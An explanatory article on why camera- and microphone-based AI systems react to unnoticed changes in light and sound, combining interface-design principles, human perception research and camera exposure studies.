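# How AI systems react to changes in light and sound that their users do not notice

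## What it means for an AI system to react to a change its user does not notice

Many AI systems, such as door cameras, voice assistants, household robots and navigation aids for people with poor sight, sense their surroundings through a camera or a microphone. Their behaviour depends on the person or object in front of them and on the surrounding light and sound. Users often miss changes in that light and sound, and then cannot find a reason why the system is behaving differently. This raises the questions of how large such reactions are and how the people who depend on a system can come to understand them.

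Ring's help page *Familiar Faces* describes a doorbell feature that sends an alert such as "Chris at Front Door" when the camera recognises a saved face, and a generic "Person" alert when distance, lighting or angle prevents recognition. Suppose a resident comes home at noon and the alert shows her name. When she stands in the same spot in the hallway at four, the alert shows only that a person is there. The sun has moved round to the window behind her, so her face is now dark against a bright background, though the hallway looks the same to her as it did at noon. According to Ring, low light and high contrast both reduce recognition.

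*Why sometimes a person's face can't be accurately recognized*, from another doorbell maker, eufy, puts one model's face recognition accuracy at 90% when someone rings in sufficient light and at 70% at night or in poor light. These are the manufacturer's own figures. Nightfall is a large change that users notice, so the drop in a slightly changed hallway is presumably smaller. How much a failure matters depends on what the recognition is used for. 9to5Google's *Google Home will try to make Nest Cam 'Familiar Faces' more reliable* reports that the security company ADT has tried to use face data from Google's Nest cameras to help unlock the door and disarm the alarm.

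### The principle of consistency

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) notes that AI systems may react differently to "lighting or noise conditions that are not recognized as distinct to end users". The paper sets out 18 guidelines for designers and makes this point in one sentence of its introduction, without measurements or a citation. It also warns that inconsistent behaviour can confuse people, erode their confidence and lead them to give up the technology, citing studies of a robot in people's homes and of search results that change during use. It is reasonable to extend that warning to changes in light and sound, but doing so still needs direct evidence.

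The behaviour they described breaks one of the oldest rules of interface design, consistency. Shneiderman puts it first in *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, a list that dates from 1985, and asks for consistent sequences of actions in similar situations. He also notes that experienced users want no surprises or changes in familiar behaviour. Under Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, users should not have to wonder whether different situations mean the same thing. Dix and colleagues gave a more exact definition in 1992, which *Further Evaluation of VLEs using HCI and Educational Metrics* cites in a comparison of online learning sites. They defined consistency as likeness in behaviour arising from similar situations or similar task objectives.

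All of these depend on the word "similar", and none specifies who judges similarity. The question rarely arises in ordinary software, because a click at noon and a click at four are the same event for both the program and the person. But a camera supplies a large grid of numbers, many of which change with the light. If two situations count as the same only when their pixels match, an engineer could defend the door camera as perfectly consistent, since the same pixels always produce the same alert. *Four Principles Fundamental to Design Practice for Human Centred Systems* ranks consistency with user expectations above every other kind, and the camera fails by that standard because the resident had every reason to expect her name again.

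### From the hallway to the alert

A sensor, an automatic adjustment, a model and a decision rule connect the hallway to the alert. These four steps form the perception pipeline, and a change in the room can affect any of them.

The sensor is a chip that measures light or a microphone that measures air pressure. These physical conditions in the hallway can differ a good deal from the resident's impression of them.

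The device then adjusts the signal without the user's involvement. Automatic exposure controls the picture's brightness, and white balance controls its colour. In phone cameras, an image signal processor turns the raw sensor data into a viewable image through stages such as colour correction and noise reduction (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020, *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*). These processors may treat a picture differently depending on the surroundings and the object in it, and phone makers typically give no access to the raw data. Devices with microphones make similar adjustments, such as automatic volume control and noise suppression.

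A camera's exposure setting can change a model's accuracy even when the model stays fixed. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) rephotographed 20 printed pictures under five light levels and ran 12 image classifiers on the results. In their reference set-up, average accuracy was 54% with the camera's automatic exposure, 31% across 27 manual exposure settings, and 79% with the best setting for each picture and model. The sample of pictures is small, and the 79% figure depends on choosing the settings after seeing the results. Larger prints and a closer zoom also raised the automatic-exposure result from 54% to 88%, with the source pictures, lights and models unchanged. A single laboratory figure for "the effect of lighting" therefore depends a good deal on how the laboratory set up the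 test.

The model receives the adjusted picture and returns scores, for example 0.84 for the resident's face. The decision rule then turns the score into an action, usually by comparing it with a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts on its model's output. Say the threshold for showing a name is 0.80. At noon the resident scores 0.84 and her name appears. At four she scores 0.78 and the alert reads "Person". This drop of 0.06 changes the alert, while a larger drop from 0.99 to 0.85 would not. These scores are invented, but real products follow rules of this kind. According to Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, a Nest camera sends a person alert instead of a familiar face alert when it cannot confidently recognize the face.

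Trouble is most to be expected in cases near the threshold, and measurements partly confirm this. Cidon and colleagues compared photographs of the same objects from five phones. When the model was right on one phone and wrong on another, its confidence was usually low on both, but in a noticeable group of cases it was very confident on one and unconfident on the other. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) reports a similar split in programs that sort text into categories. When only the arithmetic of the computation changed, a text switched categories only if the top two had nearly tied, but when the model's input changed, texts switched at a wide range of confidence levels. A change of light alters the input, so if the parallel with text holds, high confidence at noon does not guarantee the same result at four o'clock.

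The usual explanation for why the score falls when the face is the same is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. If developers trained the face model mainly on evenly lit faces, a face with a bright window behind it is unlike most of the faces the model learned from. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) says in a policy statement on guardrails for AI that systems perform worse in situations that differ from their training. The society also argues that people can hardly make up for such weaknesses with their own judgement, as they are often expected to, because the way these systems learn hides the weaknesses, sometimes even from the developers.

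Unfamiliar light can cause a system to make a wrong detection instead of none. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) followed twelve people with low vision as they used a phone app that outlines walkable paths on the screen. In strong sunlight filtered through trees, the app misclassified bright patches of grass as sidewalk and outlined them in green.

### A definition of hidden sensitivity

The term for all this is hidden sensitivity: a change in a system's behaviour caused by a change in the environment that the user does not notice or does not know to matter. A little notation makes it more exact. Let $s$ be the scene, meaning who or what is present and what anyone is saying or doing. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two environments, meaning the light and sound in which the scene takes place, and let $F(s, e)$ be the behaviour that the whole pipeline produces. The system shows hidden sensitivity for a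 given user when

$$e_1 \sim_{\text{user}} e_2 \quad \text{and} \quad F(s, e_1) \neq F(s, e_2),$$

where $\sim_{\text{user}}$ means that the user treats the two environments as the same for the purpose at hand.

Whether a system's reaction fits this definition depends on the user as much as on the system. Four of the twelve participants in *NavSight in the Wild* noticed that tree shadows led the app to misjudge sidewalks. For those four, the app's sensitivity to shadows was no longer hidden, although the other eight were using the same app. Similarly, a photographer might expect the hallway window to cause trouble when her neighbour would not.

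The relation $\sim_{\text{user}}$ is also not transitive. The resident may treat noon as the same as one o'clock, one o'clock as the same as two, and so on until dusk, yet see an obvious difference between noon and dusk if shown them side by side. A system can therefore drift far from its starting conditions without there being any moment at which its user would notice a change.

The reaction is not necessarily an error. A camera that reports "Person" instead of a name because the face is too dark to identify may be working as its designers intended, and a wrong name would be worse. But the resident sees a different alert and has no way to know that the light caused it.

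### Why the change stays hidden

A user may treat two environments as the same because her senses cannot tell them apart. Infrared light, ultrasound and fast flicker are *imperceptible* conditions of this kind. Many cameras respond to some infrared, and a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to see can leave bands of uneven brightness in a video frame. The user cannot detect these conditions by paying closer attention. She needs an instrument, and the system's own sensor may be the only one in the room.

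People can easily perceive other conditions but still don't notice them. Daylight fades over an afternoon, or a ventilation system hums steadily until people stop hearing it. These are *overlooked* conditions, and the hallway at four is one of them. The resident could see the difference if someone pointed it out or showed her two photographs.

Users often notice glare and echo but don't know that these conditions affect the machine. Such conditions are *discounted*. Someone who squints at the low sun on her doorstep thinks of it as a nuisance to her own eyes. Google's help page advises owners to check the camera's view at different times of day for glare from the sun or other light sources. An owner who has read and followed this advice knows glare as an ordinary limitation, but no advice will let her see infrared.

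The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A failing lamp's flicker can slow until it becomes visible, and a person may not notice a hum at home that a visitor hears at once. The distinction is useful mainly because informing the user helps with some conditions and not others. A sentence on a help page may be enough for a discounted condition. For an overlooked one, the user needs a prompt at the right moment, and the device has to handle an imperceptible one itself.

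### Random variation and software updates

An unexplained change in behaviour can come from the sensor rather than the room. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice with the same phone, about a second apart, without touching the phone in between. The two pictures looked identical to the naked eye, but the model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Image sensors always add some random noise, and in this case a very small difference in pixels changed the answer.

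This is run-to-run variation, and it would occur even if the light never changed, so one success at noon and one failure at four don't show that the change in the hallway affected the camera. If the camera names the resident on 19 of 20 visits at noon and 18 of 20 at four, chance could explain the difference. Something about four o'clock matters if the count drops from 19 to 6. In the notation above, $F$ gives a probability for each possible outcome, and hidden sensitivity means that these probabilities differ between $e_1$ and $e_2$.

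Some variation that looks random has a definite cause. Kasa and colleagues could reproduce their models' scores bit for bit when they repeated a run under identical conditions, but a change in padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, altered about 10% of the predicted categories. Users cannot see such a cause, but it falls outside hidden sensitivity as defined here because it lies in the computer that runs the model. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, add variation through the generative models at their core. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that outcomes can differ even across similar situations, and its authors knew of no rigorous work on how consistent agents are.

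A software update changes $F$ itself. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier research, that updates can break behaviour people relied on even when average accuracy rises. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied such losses in language models. They call them "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For example, one older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered "howler monkey". On one programming benchmark, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those.

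If the noon light returns, a camera that was reacting to light will show the name again, while the effect of an update will remain. In practice the two are harder to tell apart, because door cameras also change between updates as they add to their library of faces. Google advises owners to check that library regularly during the first few weeks and to remove wrong snapshots promptly, since a bad one can lead to further misidentification. If a resident's name disappears from the alerts one afternoon, the cause may therefore be the sunlight, a new software version or a photograph of her sister saved in the wrong folder.

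## Why people do not notice changes in light and sound

People are good at telling two lights or two sounds apart when they can compare them directly, but much worse at noticing that a whole room has slowly become dimmer, bluer or noisier. Everyone's senses work this way, which is why a hallway can look the same to a resident at noon and at four o'clock even though the light has changed.

### The just-noticeable difference

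Psychologists use the term "just-noticeable difference" for the smallest change in a stimulus that people detect at a stated rate. In a typical experiment, an observer compares two versions of a stimulus and picks, say, the brighter one. Someone who notices no difference still guesses right half the time, so experimenters often set the threshold at 75% correct, midway between chance and a perfect score. Assuming that observers either detect the difference or guess, a score of 75% means they detected it on half the trials and guessed on the rest. At this threshold, a just-noticeable difference is therefore a change that people miss about half the time even when they are trying to detect it.

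The German physiologist Ernst Weber observed in the 1830s that this difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. Weber's law puts it as

$$\frac{\Delta I}{I} = k,$$

where $I$ is the starting intensity, $\Delta I$ is the just-noticeable difference and $k$ is a constant for the sense and the task. Take $k = 0.1$ as an invented but convenient value. In a hallway lit at 100 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface), a person would just notice a change of 10 lux. Beside a window at 1,000 lux she would need a change of 100. A small lamp that adds 50 lux is then obvious in the hallway and makes no visible difference by the window. The law is an approximation which fails in very dim light, and the value of $k$ depends on how the observer makes the comparison.

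The same threshold explains why the resident does not notice the light fading from noon to dusk. If the light is 5% weaker each time she walks through the hallway, each drop is below her 10% threshold, but after 14 walks the light has fallen by about half.

### Adaptation and colour constancy

Eyes adjust to the light around them. The pupil widens or narrows, and the light-sensitive cells and the nerve circuits behind them become less responsive in bright light and more responsive in dim light. A hallway may be hundreds of times darker than the sunny street outside, but it looks normally lit to a person who has been inside for a short while. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* that ordinary camera sensors lack both the range of human vision and its ability to adapt to brightness.

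People also adapt to the colour of light. Most of the adjustment to a sudden change in colour happens within the first minute, and full adjustment can take up to five minutes, according to earlier research reviewed in *Temporal dynamics of daylight perception* (Pastilha, Gupta and colleagues, 2020).

This adjustment contributes to colour constancy, the tendency of objects to appear the same colour when the light on them changes. A sheet of paper reflects much yellower light under a table lamp than beside a north-facing window, but people call it white in both places. (A camera's white balance is meant to make a similar correction.) Colour constancy helps people recognise things, because the colour of an object is usually more useful to know than the colour of the light. But it also leaves them with a poor sense of how the light has changed.

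Constancy is incomplete, and people sometimes see its failures without concluding anything from them. *Color constancy for daylight illumination changes in anomalous trichromats and dichromats* notes that observers who match colours carefully may indicate that a surface has changed in hue or lightness and still report that the surface itself is the same. The resident might likewise see that her wall looks yellower in the afternoon and correctly think that the wall itself has not changed.

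### How far the colour of light can shift

Pearce, Crichton and colleagues (2014), in *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour Constancy Is Optimised*, measured how much the colour of a light can change before people notice. Eight observers looked into a box lit from above by adjustable LEDs. They saw it for two seconds under a reference light, then for one second under each of two test lights, with 0.4 seconds of darkness between lights. One test light was identical to the reference, and the observers had to say which. Brightness stayed almost constant, so they had to judge by colour.

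Observers reached 75% correct when the light shifted by 10.7 units toward green, 17.9 toward red, 18.0 toward yellow or 25.7 toward blue. These units, written ΔE, come from a colour scale on which equal steps are meant to look equally large. Radonjić, Pearce and colleagues (2016), in *Illumination discrimination in real and simulated scenes*, estimate that one just-noticeable difference between colours is about 4.5 units. By that estimate, the light on a whole scene can turn bluer by almost six just-noticeable differences before observers reach 75% correct. This is partly because Pearce and colleagues showed the lights one after another, whereas colour-matching experiments usually show two patches side by side. The resident also sees the two lights one after another, but hours apart.

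Daylight varies mostly between bluish and yellowish, and greenish light is rare outside dense forest. Pearce and colleagues conclude that human vision is tuned to ignore the changes it encounters most often, above all the bluish ones. If so, some of the most common changes in a room with a window are also among the hardest to see. Observers chose correctly less often when a patchwork of colours lined the box (69%) than when plain grey card did (76%), so a change of light is probably harder to notice in a furnished hallway than in a bare one.

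Radonjić and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve people viewing a real box and ten viewing a computer simulation of it. The two groups had nearly the same thresholds, again highest for shifts toward blue. These thresholds were lower than in the first study, with 15 units near the top of the range, though a more lenient criterion of 71% correct may explain some of the difference. Changing the colours of the surfaces in the simulated scene also changed the thresholds. Shifts toward blue became harder to see in a yellowish-green scene, and shifts toward red became easier to see in a reddish-blue one. The colour of a room's light is visible only through the surfaces that reflect it, so no single number of units marks a noticeable change of light in every room.

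Researchers disagree about whether these thresholds measure colour constancy. Pearce and colleagues treat a failure to notice a change in the light as a measure of constancy, while Radonjić and colleagues caution that the brain might process the light and the colours of objects separately. Weiss, Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2017), in *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*, found that the two abilities were unrelated apart from a shared bias toward blue. The dispute has little bearing on hidden sensitivity, because the thresholds show how far the light can change unnoticed, whatever the mechanism.

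### Gradual changes

Pastilha and colleagues tested whether people notice light changing colour smoothly, without the dark pause between settings that is rare in homes. Twenty-two participants sat in a small white room and heard the words "start" and "end" ten seconds apart. Between the two words, the colour of the light drifted in half of the trials and stayed the same in the rest. The participants then said whether they had seen a change.

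Average thresholds ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 units, depending on the starting colour and the direction of the drift. People in the white room were more sensitive than the observers at the box, perhaps because the room held nothing that could mask the change. Even so, daylight changes too slowly for them to notice. The researchers calculated from existing measurements that the colour of daylight shifts by at most about 0.3 units in ten seconds, roughly a tenth of the smallest average threshold. At that rate, a shift of 2.9 units would take more than a minute and a half, and the eye would have adapted to much of it by then.

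Participants also found it harder to see a strongly coloured light drift toward neutral white (threshold 7.1 units) than away from it (4.0 units). Sensitivity may explain only part of this difference, because *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy* reports that people were both better at detecting changes away from neutral and more willing to say they had seen one.

All three threshold experiments varied only colour and held brightness constant, which limits how far their results apply to real daylight. When a cloud covers the sun, brightness drops within seconds and most people see it. People also notice a change more easily when it fills more of their view, and office workers are less likely to notice lamps dimming over a distant group of desks than over their own.

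### Steady noise and room echo

People stop noticing a steady hum through habituation, a decline in response to something that continues or repeats without consequence. The sound still reaches the ear, and people can usually hear it if they listen for it, but often they notice it only when it stops. Someone who has lived with a ventilation hum for a year may sincerely describe her kitchen as quiet, and so not suspect the hum when her voice assistant mishears her.

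People often do not notice echoes in a room because of the precedence effect, in which the auditory system fuses a sound with reflections that arrive shortly after it. A voice reaches the listener directly and then again after reflecting off the walls, floor and ceiling. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so a reflection whose path is 3.4 metres longer arrives about 10 milliseconds late. At such short delays, the listener hears a single voice coming from where the speaker stands. Listeners begin to hear a separate echo when the delay exceeds roughly 5 milliseconds for a sharp click or several tens of milliseconds for continuous speech.

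Early reflections make a voice sound louder and fuller, and people can easily hear the difference between a tiled bathroom and a carpeted bedroom. Smaller differences are harder to notice. A person who rolls up a rug may not realise that the room now reflects more of her voice, but a microphone across the room picks up the added reflections.

### How much noisier a room can become

For speech, the most relevant quantity is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the voice relative to the background. McShefferty, Whitmer and Akeroyd (2015), in *The just-noticeable difference in speech-to-noise ratio*, played sentences in noise over headphones to 69 people, some with normal hearing and some with hearing loss. On each trial, participants heard two examples and judged which was clearer. On average, the ratios had to differ by 3 decibels for them to tell, regardless of how well they could hear.

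If one fan is running and someone switches on an identical one at the same distance, the noise power doubles and the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about three decibels. A listener who compares the two situations within seconds, and is trying to tell them apart, can only just do so.

People can also notice a difference that is much too small to make them act. A follow-up, *The just meaningful difference in speech-to-noise ratio* (2016), put the just-noticeable difference at 2.8 decibels, again close to 3. Other participants heard pairs of examples and said whether they would exchange their hearing device, or visit a clinic, to get the clearer one. The ratio had to improve by 6 to 8 decibels before they were willing at least half the time. Six decibels is a fourfold change in noise power. Moving closer to a smart speaker is less trouble than going to a clinic, so people might do that for a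 smaller improvement. Still, users seem to hear some increases in room noise that they do not think are worth acting on.

Listeners can miss even larger changes when these affect only some of a voice's frequencies. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, amplified single octaves of recorded sentences for 41 people with hearing loss. The just-noticeable increase was 6.3 decibels for the octave around 250 hertz, 6.7 around 1,000 hertz and 9.6 around 4,000 hertz. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises* (2019), by the same researchers, used steady noise instead of speech and found a figure of 2.8 decibels for most bands. Speech varies constantly, which probably makes an added change harder to notice. People with normal hearing might do better, but the results suggest that furniture or an open door could alter the tone of a voice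 considerably without anyone noticing.

### Light and sound outside human range

People see light with wavelengths between roughly 380 and 750 nanometres. Infrared has longer wavelengths, so a room can be full of it, from sunlight or a security camera's night-time lamp, and look no different. Young people can hear sounds up to about 20,000 hertz, but this limit falls with age, and many adults cannot hear a 16,000-hertz whine that their children hear clearly.

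A flickering light looks steady above a certain rate, called the critical fusion frequency. For a lamp that someone looks at directly, this rate is often around 50 to 60 flashes a second. It varies with the brightness and size of the light, and it is higher for flicker in brightness than for flicker in colour, as Pastilha and colleagues note. A lamp whose output follows the mains supply flickers 100 or 120 times a second, which most people see as constant light. They may still notice the flicker indirectly, for example when a quickly moving hand appears as a row of separate images.

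### Attentive observers and busy users

All the thresholds above come from people who were trying to notice a change. Pastilha and colleagues told their participants when each change might begin and end and asked them to watch closely. They also excluded people over 40, to limit differences in attention. Someone carrying shopping through a hallway has no such instructions, and she compares the light with a memory from hours earlier. She very likely notices less than the people in these experiments did, though the experiments did not test how much less.

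Laboratory thresholds can also be too high, because experiments may remove clues that people have in everyday life. A real change of light usually comes with such clues, such as a patch of sun that has moved across the floor. McShefferty and colleagues varied the overall loudness of their examples so that listeners could not use it as a guide, and further tests showed that this raised the threshold. In a real kitchen, someone might notice a change of less than 3 decibels because the noise got louder. A laboratory threshold is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of what a user will miss, but some people will still notice some changes below it.

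Training and individual ability also affect what people notice. A sound engineer, for example, may hear a room's echo as soon as she walks in. Pastilha and colleagues had to exclude one participant who seemed able to hear faint differences in the hiss of the lamps as their colour changed. The researchers had concluded from a test in an earlier study that this sound could not reveal the light.

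## How cameras turn the same scene into different images

The resident's door camera may record quite different pictures of her hallway at noon and at four o'clock, because the light has changed and the camera has adjusted its settings in response. These adjustments can cancel out a large change in the hallway before the image reaches the model, or turn a small change into a large one.

### Photons and noise

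A camera sensor is a grid of pixels, each of which collects photons, the particles of light, during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so two pixels that face the same evenly lit wall collect slightly different numbers of them. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, its count typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. The pixel's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}.$$

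A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has noise of about 100 photons, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. If the light drops tenfold and the exposure stays the same, the pixel collects 1,000 photons with noise of about 32, so the ratio falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to about 32. The ratio falls faster in very dim scenes because the sensor's electronics add noise that does not shrink with the light.

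The same rule applies to different parts of one picture. A face in front of a window may send the camera a tenth as much light as the window does, so the face has the worse ratio even though it is the only part that matters for recognition. A pixel can also hold only so much charge, and where the light is bright enough to fill it, the picture shows white with no detail.

### Exposure and gain

A camera can collect more photons by exposing each frame for longer. Doubling the exposure time doubles the number of photons and multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by about 1.4, but anything that moves during the exposure blurs. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 1.5 centimetres in a hundredth of a second and 15 centimetres, about the width of a face, in a tenth. A wider lens opening also lets in more light, but it leaves less of the scene in focus, and many small cameras have a fixed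 opening.

Gain, which photographers know as ISO, multiplies the signal after the sensor has collected the light. A gain of ten restores the brightness of a picture taken in a tenth of the light. But it also multiplies the noise by ten, so the signal-to-noise ratio in the example above stays at 32 instead of returning to 100. The picture's owner may not notice the extra grain on a phone screen.

Automatic exposure chooses these settings from the picture itself. A simple method, which *JOCA* appears to treat as a standard baseline for newer camera controls, measures the average brightness of the frame and pulls it toward half of the maximum. *JOCA* (2025) gives the correction factor as

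$$\frac{0.5\,M_{\text{white}}}{I_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $M_{\text{white}}$ is the brightest possible value and $I_{\text{mean}}$ is the current average. The method splits the correction between exposure time and gain, each of which changes by the square root of the factor.

This arithmetic can explain the resident's missing name. Suppose the low sun brightens the window behind her until the frame's average reaches 80% of the maximum. The factor is then 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and the camera darkens the whole picture by more than a third. Her face becomes darker even if the same amount of light falls on it. Many cameras reduce this problem by giving extra weight to faces or to the centre of the frame.

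### White balance

White balance corrects for the colour of the light by scaling the red, green and blue parts of the picture separately. The camera first has to estimate the light's colour. One old method assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey, which fails when something large and colourful enters the frame. If the resident hangs a big red coat in the hallway, a camera using this method will treat some of the red as coming from the lamp and shift the entire picture, including her face, toward blue-green. Strong corrections also amplify noise. For example, a warm lamp gives off little blue light, so the camera has to multiply a weak and noisy blue signal.

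Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, measured how much white-balance errors reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. They used software to imitate five white-balance settings in two processing styles on the test pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Six classifiers lost 10 to 11 percentage points of accuracy on the altered pictures. In a smaller test, they processed 518 raw photographs with wrong settings, using software that closely matches a camera's own processing. Two classifiers lost about 6 points, one of them falling from 79% to 73%. Data augmentation, here training on miscoloured copies of pictures, brought that classifier back to 79%.

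These classifiers are now more than ten years old, and many of the colour errors were strong, but Afifi and Brown's explanation for the losses is still useful. People tend to throw away photographs with an obvious colour cast, so the online collections used to train models contain few of them. A badly balanced picture therefore differs from what the model was trained on, which is a form of distribution shift. Someone standing in the hallway cannot see the cast because it exists only in the picture.

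### A robot arm in a dim room

Automatic camera settings can also protect a model from changes in room lighting. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) dimmed the light around a low-cost robot arm with two ordinary USB cameras, one fixed in front of the arm and one on its wrist. Four control models, called policies, had each learned from the same 50 demonstrations to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each policy made ten attempts at about 520 lux, roughly the light of a bright office, and ten more at about 45 lux.

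The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light, and no policy gained or lost more than one success in ten attempts. Low light may have made little difference because the images darkened much less than the scene did. The light at the two cameras fell more than tenfold, but the mean brightness of the images fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and by Cowling's estimate these figures correspond to about 7% and 38% less light. Both cameras had automatic exposure and white balance switched on, which most likely compensated for the rest of the drop.

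The policies therefore never had to work from dark images, so the experiment doesn't show that they could. The correction seems to have degraded the images only slightly. If the cameras exposed each frame for longer, blur could have increased, but the images showed no sign of it after an adjustment for brightness. Noise probably did increase, but this can't be seen in the recordings because video compression removes most of the grain.

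Cowling never locked the exposure, so the role of the automatic settings is inferred from the images. Each policy also had only ten attempts at each light level, and a test that small would detect a fall in the true success rate from 70% to 40% only about one time in eight. The pooled result is more informative, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 19. Cowling estimates a probability of about 2% that the true average drop is at least 20 points, and 19% that it is at least 10 points.

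The low-light attempts also took place a day later, and turning off the lamps and screening the windows changed the light's colour and direction as well as its brightness. One person, who knew which condition was running, placed the ball and judged every attempt. An accidental repeat showed how much the results vary by chance. When one policy repeated its ten low-light attempts, it again succeeded seven times, but its result matched the first run at only six of the ten ball positions. Two unrelated runs with the same success rate would match about as often.

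Cowling used a lux meter to match the normal light to the light in the training recordings, but the front camera's images still came out warmer than those recordings and 47% more saturated in colour. The low-light images, taken with a small fraction of the light, matched the recordings closely. A lux meter measures the amount of light, not its colour, so a careful person can match the brightness of two rooms and miss a difference in colour. The success rates showed no effect of this mismatch, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one.

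### Camera settings that suit the model

Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, which may not suit a model. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with real light instead of software effects. They displayed 2,000 photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, using many combinations of exposure time, gain and lens opening. The resulting 202,000 pictures form the ImageNet-ES dataset.

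ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, was right on 86.3% of the original photographs but on only 32.2% of the pictures taken with automatic exposure. It averaged 50.2% across 27 manual settings and reached 80.1% with the best one. A much larger model, DINOv2-g, fell less, from 94.7% to 84.3% under automatic exposure. Some of the pictures that worked best for ResNet-50 were so pale that people would struggle to make out the subject, and some of those that worked worst were easy for people to make out.

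Switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, depending on the model. With fixed manual settings, the change reached 18.2 points in the worst case. This fits Cowling's explanation that automatic exposure compensates for much of a change in room light. But the lamps had less effect here than they would on a real object, because the screen produced its own light.

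A bright screen in a dark room is also hard for automatic exposure. The dark surroundings lower the average brightness, so the camera may brighten the frame until the screen washes out. Yuan and colleagues' printed pictures likewise gave better results under automatic exposure when they filled more of the frame.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) followed up ImageNet-ES with a new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. They repeated the experiment under six lighting conditions with subjects that gave off no light of their own, which makes it possible to check how much the screen mattered. They also proposed Lens, a method for controlling the camera that takes several pictures with different settings, runs the model on each and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. The table gives the average accuracy of twelve models.

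| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES (glowing screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (no glow) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Manual setting picked at random | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and model, known only afterwards | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Automatic exposure did worse than a random setting with the glowing screen but better than a random setting without it, so the screen probably explains part of its poor results in the first dataset. It still did far worse than Lens in both datasets. The results in the bottom row are somewhat inflated, because a model that gets 27 tries at each picture will sometimes be right by luck.

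Lens takes 2.41 seconds to capture all 27 pictures, and a visitor may move in that time. A faster version takes 0.16 seconds but is less accurate. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, one small model's accuracy was 25.1% with the faster version, compared with 34.6% with the full version and 13.1% with automatic exposure. Lens also fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that risk in *Measurement Plasticity*. Their method first selects the pictures that produce activity inside the model most like that produced by ordinary photographs. It then makes several altered copies of each, keeps the least uncertain predictions and takes a vote. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scored 49.0% on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure, 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with this method. Changing the brightness and colours of the automatic-exposure pictures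 in software did not help. Im and colleagues conclude that later processing often cannot recover what the sensor failed to record. They recommend their method for scenes that stay still, such as those in front of a fixed security camera.

A moving robot cannot take many pictures of the same view, and it must keep balancing the extra light from a longer exposure against the extra blur. *ADEPT* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2026) describes a camera controller for a wheeled robot that estimates distances from a single camera. The controller predicts how much the current settings are harming the distance estimates and uses recent predictions to choose the next settings. It also limits exposure time when the robot moves fast or turns. At the robot's top turning speed of one radian a second, a 32-millisecond exposure would smear the view by almost two degrees.

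Across three scenes and three light levels, the average relative error in distance was 0.061 with this controller and 0.071 with the camera's built-in automatic exposure, a reduction of 14.6%. With the controller, the robot processed about 3.4 frames a second instead of 4.9. With automatic exposure, the average error was higher at about 70 lux (0.074) than in dimmer light below 5 lux (0.066). Kim and colleagues describe one spinning turn in bright light when the automatic exposure was long enough to blur a table leg. The bright light also flickered, which may have added to the error.

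### Lamps that flicker

Many LED lamps switch on and off repeatedly, and they look brighter when they are on for more of each cycle. Designers of car lights generally keep the rate above 90 cycles a second (90 hertz), where people usually see a steady light. Miller and Irvin (2024) argue in *What the Flicker Is Going on Here?* that the accepted rates need rethinking for health and comfort, and that lamps that pulse should do so much faster.

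Take a lamp that pulses at 90 hertz and is lit for 10% of the time. Each cycle lasts 11.11 milliseconds, of which the lamp is lit for 1.11. On a sunny day, a camera may expose each frame for only 1 millisecond. It records some of the lamp's light if the exposure begins while the lamp is lit or up to 1 millisecond before, which is a window of 2.11 milliseconds in each cycle. If exposures begin at random moments, the probability of missing the lamp completely is

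$$1 - \frac{1.11 + 1}{11.11} \approx 0.81.$$

The lamp therefore looks unlit in about 81% of frames, while a person beside the camera sees it shining steadily.

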